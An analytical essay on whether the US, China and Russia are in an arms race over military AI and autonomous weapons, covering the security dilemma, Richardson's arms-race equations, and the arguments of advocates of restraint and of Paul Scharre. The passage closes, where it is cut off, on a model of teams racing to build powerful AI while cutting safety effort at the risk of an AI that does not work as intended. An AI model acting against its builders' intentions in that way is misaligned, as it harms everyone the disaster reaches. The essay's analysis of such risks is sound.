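# The risk of an unrestrained arms race in military AI and autonomous weapons

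## What an arms race in military AI means and why it is feared now

An arms race is a rivalry in which states build up their forces faster than usual because of what the other side builds. Military AI is software, mostly based on machine learning, that armed forces use to sense, analyse, plan, decide or act. In an arms race in military AI, the United States and China would each put such software into their drones, ships and headquarters sooner than they otherwise would because the other was doing the same. Russia is the third power in most accounts. The worst fear is of an unrestrained race, in which no agreement limits what anyone may build or use. Analysts disagree about whether "arms race" is the right term, partly because some scholars define it more strictly than people do in everyday use.

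The Cold War missile competition shows how an arms race works. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, recount it briefly in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The United States held a nuclear lead in the 1940s and 1950s and enlarged its stockpile to keep it. By the early 1960s much of the lead had gone, and both sides kept looking for an edge through bigger bombs, several warheads on one missile, and defences against incoming missiles. Even defences could drive the race, because each side's safety depended on its ability to hit back after an attack. A shield that might stop retaliation looked to the other side like preparation for a first strike, and the obvious response was to build more missiles.

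Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm. Washington and Moscow lacked strategic stability, a condition in which no side gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. In Fujimoto and Benz's reading, this instability pushed them into negotiating limits.

### Software that learns and weapons that act alone

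Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of rules written by a person. Someone might supply a hundred thousand aerial photographs with every tank marked, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the markings. The program can then pick out tanks in new photographs, but it does worse when those differ from the training photographs, for example because they show snow or a type of tank that nobody included. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that armed forces may have little data on the events that matter most, such as the opening of a nuclear attack. AI models have become far more capable since 2021, but there are still no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train them on.

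Autonomy is how much a machine does without a person acting, and a machine can have it without having learned anything. A naval mine explodes when it senses a hull, without anyone deciding at that moment to sink that particular ship. (Mines are still in use. On 3 December 2026 Iran claimed that another tanker had caught fire after hitting one, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.) An army can also use machine learning without a weapon, for instance to sort applications from recruits. Machine learning can make a weapon more autonomous by letting it tell a rocket launcher from a lorry, because a crew can then send it to hunt over a wide area and recognise launchers by itself.

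Public debate often treats three kinds of system as one, though they divide the work between person and machine quite differently. Suppose an army wants to destroy a howitzer hidden in a wood.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone steers it over a radio link from some miles away. Software may hold the aircraft level, but the operator watches its video, finds the target and decides whether to strike.

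A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve or reject. It can run entirely at headquarters. For example, it might compare satellite pictures with intercepted radio signals, mark a spot in a wood as a probable howitzer, and suggest which battery should fire.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a crew could launch one towards a wood with a description of a howitzer, and the weapon would use its sensors and software to identify and attack one, even if no person had ever seen it.

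Much of the confusion comes from the word "drone", which means only that nobody is aboard. A US drone boat picked up the pilot of an American F-16 that went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to two people who spoke to ABC News for its *Iran live updates* (2026), but a sailor may have been steering the boat remotely. Russia launched 127 drones at Ukraine in the night before 6 December, by the Ukrainian air force's count in Culverwell's *Russian attacks kill 13 and injure 62 over past day* (2026). That count shows the scale of the bombardment but not how many of the drones, if any, chose their own targets. A drone that flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target.

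Some cases are hard to classify. A pilot may steer a drone until jamming cuts the radio link, and software then takes over for the last few hundred metres. If the pilot had already marked the target, a person still chose it, but if the software searches for a new one, the drone has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each of a long list of proposed targets is nominally using decision support, but may be exercising little judgment.

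Decision support gets less press coverage than autonomous weapons, but it is central to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the services. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Fujimoto and Benz place AI chiefly in the second, where software sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Part of the strategy also covers the communications through which leaders control nuclear weapons. This connects military AI to the older nuclear dangers, even though it does not put an AI system in charge of a launch.

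### Why AI is not like a missile

CNAS compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies with thousands of uses, some of them military. Unlike a missile, which is a discrete object with one purpose, an engine can drive a tank or a tractor, so a government that limited engines would also be regulating agriculture.

Fujimoto and Benz cite three further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison described in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and compete for their own reasons. Nuclear weapons are physical and need a large, visible industry, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. And AI changes so quickly that a treaty may be out of date by the time negotiators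 finish it. The point about small laboratories no longer holds for the strongest models, which are now developed in enormous data centres, although a finished model can still be copied like any other file.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), examines the contest to build AI that matches people across most tasks. In it, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined, and so often identical in function, that checking on a rival's military AI would mean prying into both its military and its economic secrets. Few governments would accept that. Hardware is easier to check because satellites can photograph drones on a runway, but the photographs can't show whether the drones' software requires an operator's permission.

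### Limits, checks and warnings

In arms control, states that may be enemies agree to limit how they develop, hold, deploy or use weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, directly addressed the dilemma over shields. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to like or trust each other to see its advantage. Each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against missiles, so each could count on being able to retaliate without building more warheads.

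They did need verification, a way for each party to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Verification can depend on small physical details. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz write that the two looked identical from the outside. Their warheads differed, however, so experts built a neutron detector that inspectors could use to tell the missiles apart. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because nobody can yet measure a model in a way that experts everywhere would accept as proof of how it will behave.

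A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, data exchange or a hotline, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other without limiting their weapons. CNAS cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft operating close to one another, including signals to show their intentions. The agreement was meant to keep a near-collision from turning into a battle, and it did not reduce either fleet.

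For autonomous weapons no treaty sets specific limits, although states have discussed them for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### The tensions of 2026

Meanwhile, the older limits on nuclear weapons have lapsed. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, and it was the last one limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Nukes Without Limits*.

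In September 2025 Moscow offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the deadline passed without a formal American answer. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington instead wants an agreement that covers all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START left out, and addresses China's growing stockpile. Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that his country would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if Washington started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster. Without inspectors to check, each side's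 restraint now depends on its guess about the other's.

New START did not cover AI, but its end is relevant because the governments that would have to agree on limits for military AI have just let a much simpler agreement lapse, one that limited weapons they already knew how to count. The Federation of American Scientists adds that budget cuts at the State Department and other agencies have left the United States with less capacity to carry out a successor, even if one were politically possible.

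China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal and has long held that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, Arms Control Today reports in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In February 2026 Beijing privately warned that another arms sale to Taiwan, worth perhaps $20 billion, could derail a visit by Trump. Washington has also restricted sales of the most advanced AI processors to China since October 2022, citing Chinese military use as a reason, though the terms have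 changed more than once. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading-edge chips, so the disputes over chips and Taiwan are hard to separate.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the strategic stability talks between Washington and Moscow. The war continues, though Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that European, Ukrainian and American officials met in early December 2026 to prepare for peace talks with Russia. Drones have become so important in the war that interruptions in satellite support for Ukraine's drones weakened Kyiv's position, according to AP.

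A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not end it. ABC News reports that in early December talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Besides creating ill will, these wars could encourage militaries to field AI weapons before they have been properly tested. CNAS observes that the temptation to do this with new weapons has historically been strongest just before and during wars, and it suggests poison gas in the First World War as a case.

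There are some signs of cooperation among the three big powers. Trump and Xi Jinping had their third substantial meeting of the year in November 2026, and Xi described relations as "generally stable and improved". On 19 November the two joined Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of its kind, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. Arms Control Today noted one possible opening: Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, though it is unclear how significant the omission is.

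### Four positions

People who follow these events disagree about what they mean. Some hold that an arms race in military AI is already under way and that governments must agree to restrain it before it leads to a war none of them wanted. Others see ordinary competition, in which armed forces adopt AI much as they once adopted computers, and would manage its particular dangers without calling it a race. A more hawkish camp agrees that there is a race but argues that the United States and its allies must win it before seeking limits, because a rival will accept limits only when it cannot hope to get ahead. A fourth group believes that an "epistemic community", meaning specialists in rival countries who share an understanding of the danger, helped make nuclear arms control possible. They think restraint in military AI is weak because no such community presses for it.

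## The case that an arms race is under way and must be restrained

The best-known warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons is an open letter that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by then, Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counted 3,037 the following January.

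The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need materials that are expensive and hard to get, so the signatories expected every significant military to mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to terrorists and dictators. The letter called for a ban before the race began.

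Those four paragraphs are too short to explain why one country's programme would make a race inevitable rather than just likely. Two years later, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), by a physicist and a political scientist, supplied much of the missing reasoning. It distinguishes two dangers. The first is that when one side deploys weapons, the other does the same, which prompts the first to deploy more. The second is that the weapons give each side a reason to shoot early in a crisis. Each danger can worsen the other, as happened when the Cold War arms race produced missiles with several warheads and those missiles made a first strike more tempting.

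*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) adds that governments will face less political resistance at home, and so will start wars more readily, when they lose machines instead of soldiers. In 2026 Fujimoto and Benz urged AI researchers to help lead arms control.

The claim that an arms race is under way is narrower than headlines about an "AI arms race" suggest. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, reject that phrase for the general contest over AI, which private companies lead and which mostly does not involve weapons. But they accept that states could race to build autonomous weapons.

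### How states that want safety end up racing

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the dilemma by comparing states with householders. Someone who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars. States seldom have anything so harmless available. Before the First World War Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. German colonies and merchant ships were at its mercy whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, Britain saw a weapon aimed at itself. (Jervis thinks the British were right about that, but often blind to how their own fleet looked from Berlin.)

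No authority above states can enforce their promises, and a peaceful government cannot bind its successors. So each state has to ask what would happen if it held back and its rival did not. For Jervis, this fear of being exploited matters most. A country can wait and see if it could survive being cheated, but not if it expects a rival's breakthrough to destroy it. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that losing the race would almost certainly be catastrophic. Anyone who expects AI to decide the next war will reason as the supporters did.

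The dilemma is much worse at some times than at others, and Jervis traces the difference to two variables.

The danger of an arms race depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If it takes less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack, arming tends to die down. Say one side adds ten units. The other restores its safety with six, the first answers with three or four, and before long neither has much reason to continue. If it takes more than a dollar, the replies grow. Timing also matters, because when the side that strikes first is likely to win, even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike.

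Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded most leaders that attack had the advantage, so they armed heavily, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and planned to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but leaders learned this only after the First World War had begun.

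Jervis's other variable is whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. If states could protect themselves with purely defensive weapons, such as forts, peaceful governments could recognise each other by what they bought. An aggressor would give warning, because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. A ban on offensive weapons would also be an obvious treaty to sign. Jervis considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. He admits that few weapons meet this test. For example, German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but a well-placed reserve of French tanks could have stopped them.

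Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and rivals can often both feel safe. Most of history was like this. |
| **Defensive arms look different** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can arm without alarming each other and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable: no peaceful state has a reason to buy attack weapons. |

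Software makes it harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is Jervis's second variable. A few hundred armed drones that patrol a border and attack vehicles crossing it could also cross the border and attack vehicles on the other side, and the only difference might be the map in their memory. An observer also can't see how much the drones decide for themselves, because autonomy may amount to one checkbox on an operator's screen, as Altmann and Sauer point out. Even automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which are among the most defensive weapons, become ambiguous when they can also fire back at the launcher. The warning time that Jervis counted on shrinks as well, because a software update takes minutes.

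The first variable is harder to judge. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of drones to favour the attacker, since they can arrive from many directions at once and overwhelm the defences. But they also list possible defences, including microwaves, lasers, radio jammers, nets and trained hunting birds, and concede that it is unclear which side will prevail. If defence does, military AI belongs in the top right-hand box of the table, which is uncomfortable but not disastrous. The doubly dangerous world arises only if attackers have the advantage or governments think they do, as in 1914.

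### Richardson's equations

Jervis remarks that one theory of arms races fits the years before 1914 well. Its author was Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing down the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares its place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. The model consists of two lines:

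dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, and dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's level is changing. Three things determine that speed:

- **ky is the reaction to the rival.** The more arms the other country has, the faster this one builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts.
- **−ax is fatigue.** Arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them, so a country's own stockpile slows its building. A larger a means a stronger brake.
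- **g is grievance.** It is the push to arm that would remain if the rival had nothing at all. For a contented country it is negative.

In the second line l, b and h do the same jobs for the other country.

Building stops when both speeds are zero, at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two fatigue terms exceeds the product of the two reaction terms, the two countries will move towards those levels from any starting point. If kl is larger, they move away from those levels.

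Take two identical countries with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, starting from no arms at all. With k = l = 0.5, each settles at 20. At that level the rival's arms push a country to build at a rate of 10, grievance adds another 10, and fatigue pulls back by exactly 20. With k = l = 0.9 they settle at 100, where a push of 90 plus 10 meets a drag of 100. With k = l = 1.2 the push is always bigger than the drag, however high the level, and there is no ceiling. (The formula gives −50, which no army can own.)

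| Reaction (k and l) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 86 | 319 | 2,680 | none |

An unrestrained race, then, is one in which the countries' reaction to each other outweighs cost and weariness, so they keep building until something else stops them, such as a treaty, a bankruptcy, a war or a change of mind. In a race with a ceiling, cost and weariness eventually stop the building, but the race can still be wasteful. The countries in the middle row of the table end up with five times the arms of those in the top row and are no further ahead of each other. An unrestrained race would also be hard to recognise early, because the middle and bottom rows differ by about one unit after one year.

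An arms race can happen even if neither country is aggressive. If the reaction stays at 1.2 but both countries are content and have no grievance against each other (g = h = −10), there is a threshold at 50. They disarm if both start below it and race without limit if both start above it. The university lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* recount that Richardson suspected people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

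A third power can also remove the ceiling. Smith notes that three countries together may be unstable even if each pair is stable. For example, two countries that react to each other at a rate of 0.6 would settle at 25 each. If a third joins and each country reacts to both of the others at 0.6, the total reaction is 1.2 and the ceiling disappears. The United States, China and Russia could therefore race without limit even if no two of them would do so alone.

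Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the points fell almost on a straight line, though there were only four of them. The fit put the reaction term about 0.73 a year above the fatigue term. On his reading, the arms race began because goodwill between the alliances could offset only about £195 million of combined spending, and they were already spending slightly more than that in 1909.

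### What the equations leave out

The most important omission from Richardson's arms race equations is choice. He called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They don't account for people negotiating, bluffing or noticing that the race is going badly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the work of people who saw that their arms race was going badly and negotiated limits.

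The equations also don't specify what x measures. Richardson used money, and warships or warheads would also work, but military AI has no obvious unit. One software update might improve ten thousand drones without increasing the number of drones or recorded spending.

Smith explains that spending can grow exponentially in two countries even if neither is reacting to the other. Arms manufacturers may be lobbying successfully in both, or both may be worried about a third country. Surveys of the research have found limited evidence that equations of Richardson's type describe real spending over time. India and Pakistan appeared to fit them well between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time they became nuclear powers.

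A small change in the assumptions can also remove the danger. If each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, rather than to the rival's total, their arms levels always settle. With the numbers above, both countries would stop at 10, the same level as if they had no rival. Richardson reasonably rejected this version because arms races do occur, but this means he chose the equations partly because they could produce a race.

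An arms race in Richardson's sense need not end in war. Smith observes that exponential growth could lead to bankruptcy instead, and Richardson knew of wars that began without an arms race. The model describes how frightened states could arm without limit, but determining whether they are doing so now requires evidence from their budgets and forces.

### Why AI could make a race worse

This camp names four features of military AI that would make a race harder to stop than the missile race was. Each can be expressed in Richardson's model as a stronger reaction or weaker fatigue. When reactions are almost as strong as fatigue, a small change in either can greatly raise the ceiling or remove it. In the middle row of the table, reactions are 0.9, fatigue is 1 and the ceiling is 100. If fatigue falls to 0.95, the ceiling doubles to 200, and if it falls to 0.9, there is no ceiling.

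**Military autonomy is easy to copy, which weakens restraint and brings more competitors into the race.** Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy depends mainly on software, which anyone can copy without effort and hackers can steal. Much of the hardware is civilian. By the time they wrote, the laser sensors that driverless cars use to detect their surroundings had already fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker listed a processor for it that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export limit of 2023 began at 4,800 trillion. Rules meant to keep China from training the largest AI models therefore did nothing to stop it from obtaining chips good enough for a drone.

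This argument has limits. A stolen program does not come with an airframe, a sensor or a warhead, and Altmann and Sauer expect crude copies to fall well short of what a professional army would accept. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the bottleneck will be military data for training the software. That is one reason to expect many countries to have autonomous weapons but only a few to have very good ones.

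**Hidden capabilities intensify an arms race.** Satellite photographs of missile silos gave each side in the Cold War some idea of what the other had, but photographs reveal little about software. Governments and manufacturers are vague about how much their weapons do without an operator, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human in the loop" can now mean someone who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. A cautious general who can't find out what the rival has will plan for the worst, and the rival will see those plans and do the same. Secrecy could occasionally calm a race by keeping a rival from learning that a weapon exists, but both sides already know that the other is working on AI.

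**Pressure for speed affects both the arms race and how crises unfold.** A drone that has to wait for an operator's signal will tend to lose to one that does not. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not give machines lethal authority, and would delegate authority only in areas that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Work was describing a security dilemma, in which his country preferred restraint but he doubted that it could safely hold back alone.

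Altmann and Sauer then consider what could happen if hostile swarms came close together during a crisis. The software on one side might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame and, with only a fraction of a second to respond, evade or fire. The software on the other side would then react to that. The two sides can't test this interaction beforehand, because neither will share its programs with the other. In a similar interaction in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other and drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. No authority can suspend a battle between two states the way one can suspend trading on a stock exchange. During the Cold War people had minutes or hours to find out that an alarm was false, and Altmann and Sauer fear that the pursuit of speed will eliminate that time.

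**Governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.** Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then, they argue, deaths among a country's own soldiers help deter its government from starting a war or push it to end one. Without those deaths, a powerful country can attack a weak one with less opposition from its voters. The weak country, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, may turn to terrorism or assassination to hurt the invader. Between equally powerful countries, the more likely result is a series of small clashes, any of which could escalate. On this argument, better technology doesn't help, because more capable weapons reduce the number of soldiers a country needs to send.

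The 2015 letter acknowledges that machines might save lives as well as lower the threshold for war. A government may also find it easier to let an attack pass when it has lost only a machine. Deciding which effect is stronger requires evidence on escalation. But war-weariness is part of the fatigue that slows arming in Richardson's model, so if this camp is right, machines would weaken the restraint on arming as well as the reluctance to fight.

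### The restraint they want

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" is a weak point because it presupposes that someone can tell offensive from defensive software. This dilemma is so hard to escape precisely because the two are difficult to tell apart.

Altmann and Sauer avoid the problem by drawing the line at human control. They want a binding treaty, agreed before the weapons spread, barring states from deploying or using weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human control. The treaty would ban that practice but not the underlying technology. Their precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states added to the CCW in 1995 without giving up other uses of lasers.

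They considered three measures short of a ban. They thought a temporary halt would be too easy to break, and a voluntary code of conduct might help with legal worries but would do nothing for stability. The third was a deal among the leading powers to keep autonomous swarms away from each other and from nuclear weapons. They thought no capable state would accept it because it would have to give up too much. That objection is odd, since a complete ban would require the same states to give up even more. Their answer seems to be that a ban would also bring larger benefits, and that in 2017 nobody yet had much to give up, though that second point is much weaker now.

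One proposal for verification is a "glass box", a recorder inside every relevant weapon that would store what the weapon sensed and what its operator ordered. At the moment of each attack, it would also log the time and a short code computed from the record. If anyone later altered the record, it would no longer match the code. A state accused of letting its weapons choose their own targets would hand over the records for the attack in question. This avoids the difficulty, raised by Fujimoto and Benz, that nobody can yet measure how an AI model will behave, because an inspector would only need to know what a person did. But the records would be checked only after an attack, so they would not stop a state from keeping an autonomous mode ready for the first day of a war. Whether rivals would accept the recorders would have to be settled in treaty talks.

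Sauer maintained this position in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), where he argued that regulation is imperative because the strategic and ethical risks of unchecked autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

By 2024 others who favoured restraint were asking for less. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still like a ban on weapons that kill without a person's direct involvement, but they think the chance for one is passing because the major powers have already committed to autonomy. They instead ask governments to agree on levels of autonomy and say which are acceptable, publish what their weapons can do and where they have used them, and let journalists and independent monitors observe. They oppose controls on chips and basic AI research because they expect such controls to harm science more than weapons programmes.

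Their most unusual demand is that no army send machines into battle without a meaningful number of its own people there too. This follows from their argument about the political consequences of war, since a government with soldiers in danger has a reason to hesitate. It would be very hard to win support for this demand, because a defence minister would have to tell soldiers' families that a machine could have done the job, and that the government sent their children partly to make itself more reluctant to fight.

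## The case that this is competition to be managed, not an arms race

Paul Scharre shares many of the fears behind the 2015 letter, but he thinks the term "arms race" is wrong and may do harm. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that armed forces are competing over AI but not racing, and that governments should address the dangers of that competition.

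### The strict definition

He takes his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 set four conditions for an arms race:

- Two or more states increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time.
- They do so because of their rivalry, not because of pressures at home.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their military capabilities are roughly comparable.

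Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. By this measure, a state that modernises its forces with a rival in mind is not in an arms race as long as its budget grows at the normal rate. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but unusually fast growth is a common criterion.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions. His objection is about spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the total of more than $700 billion.

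If Wallace's test applies to total military spending, that figure rules out an AI arms race in 2020. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, from $5 billion to $40 billion. But states can also race in one kind of weapon, as Britain and Germany did with warships before 1914, one of Scharre's examples. Testing for that kind of race requires knowing how fast spending on military AI is growing in both countries, which a single year's share of one country's budget can't show.

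Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Bloomberg's estimate came to about 1% of the budget and that the Pentagon had no good figure of its own. "That's not an arms race," he said. "That's not even a priority." American budgets for military autonomy have grown a good deal since the 2020 estimate, so his argument from spending needs newer numbers.

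### Electricity, engines and adoption

His other argument, that AI is not a weapon, does not depend on the budget. The political scientist Michael Horowitz likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), three years before CNAS made a similar comparison. Two countries that electrify at the same time for fear of falling behind may be competing hard, but most of the electricity goes to factories and homes.

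That sort of competition can still decide which countries are powerful. Scharre points out that between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while output per head in Russia, which industrialised late, grew by 7%. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing. By 1900 it had 6% and Europe had 62%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. He expects the civilian uses of AI to matter more in the long run than the military ones, because productivity gains compound.

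The comparison proves less than it seems to. The combustion engine was not a weapon either, but it made tanks and bombers possible, and states could race to build those. Diehl and Lambach draw this distinction between an arms race and the general-purpose technology that can supply it.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the military AI rivalry between the US and China as an "adoption competition". He expects both countries' armed forces to have access to roughly the same AI. Even if the best American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, he says the US military is "charitably five years behind the frontier", and perhaps ten, so that lead gives it no advantage. The advantage goes to whichever force works out how to use the technology, as armies once had to do with the tank.

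Others have since reached similar conclusions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), in *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), sees China's progress more as a contest of adoption than of technology. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, sees the American gap in military AI as institutional, not technological. If they are right, matching a rival's buildup would often be wasteful, because more drones do little for an army that can't absorb the ones it has.

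Competition over adoption can still be intense. FPRI describes the Pentagon as treating adoption itself as a race, on the premise that the side that learns and fields fastest will win.

### Belief in a race

This camp mainly fears that states which believe they are in a race will field weapons before testing them properly. Each would do so because it expected the other to, and their haste would then seem to confirm that they were in a race.

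Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, report that nearly 88% of participants at a 2019 colloquium thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years. They doubt that "arms race" is the right term, but think the perception of a race matters as much as the reality. In the same collection, the engineer Missy Cummings adds that a country could fake its AI, perhaps by having hidden people do the machine's supposed work, and its rivals might then spend heavily to match a capability that doesn't exist.

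Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 servicemembers. The programme's managers had planned 103 tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect but, under schedule pressure, carried out 33. That effect later caused the April 2000 crash, which killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

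Scharre argues that even slow military bureaucracies can rush, citing the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment but still went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces also tolerate accidents to a degree few other employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American servicemembers, nearly a third of all servicemember deaths in that period.

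However, neither aircraft was part of a race with a rival. The two cases show that deadlines lead people to skip tests, but not that fear of China or Russia would set the deadlines. Scharre's evidence for the second point is older and weaker. Like CNAS, he cites poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on it, and which gave neither side much advantage.

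More direct evidence came in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a strategy to speed up military AI. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. This is very close to the reasoning Scharre warned about, but he does not want the Pentagon to slow down. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he wrote that the strategy "rightly focuses on speed", that bureaucracy, not ethics, holds adoption back, and that the Pentagon's methods for making sure AI works must catch up.

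### Racing to the precipice

How much safety would competitors give up in order to win? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out an answer for teams that are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe their model:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building the AI.
- **Safety effort**, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). It is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.
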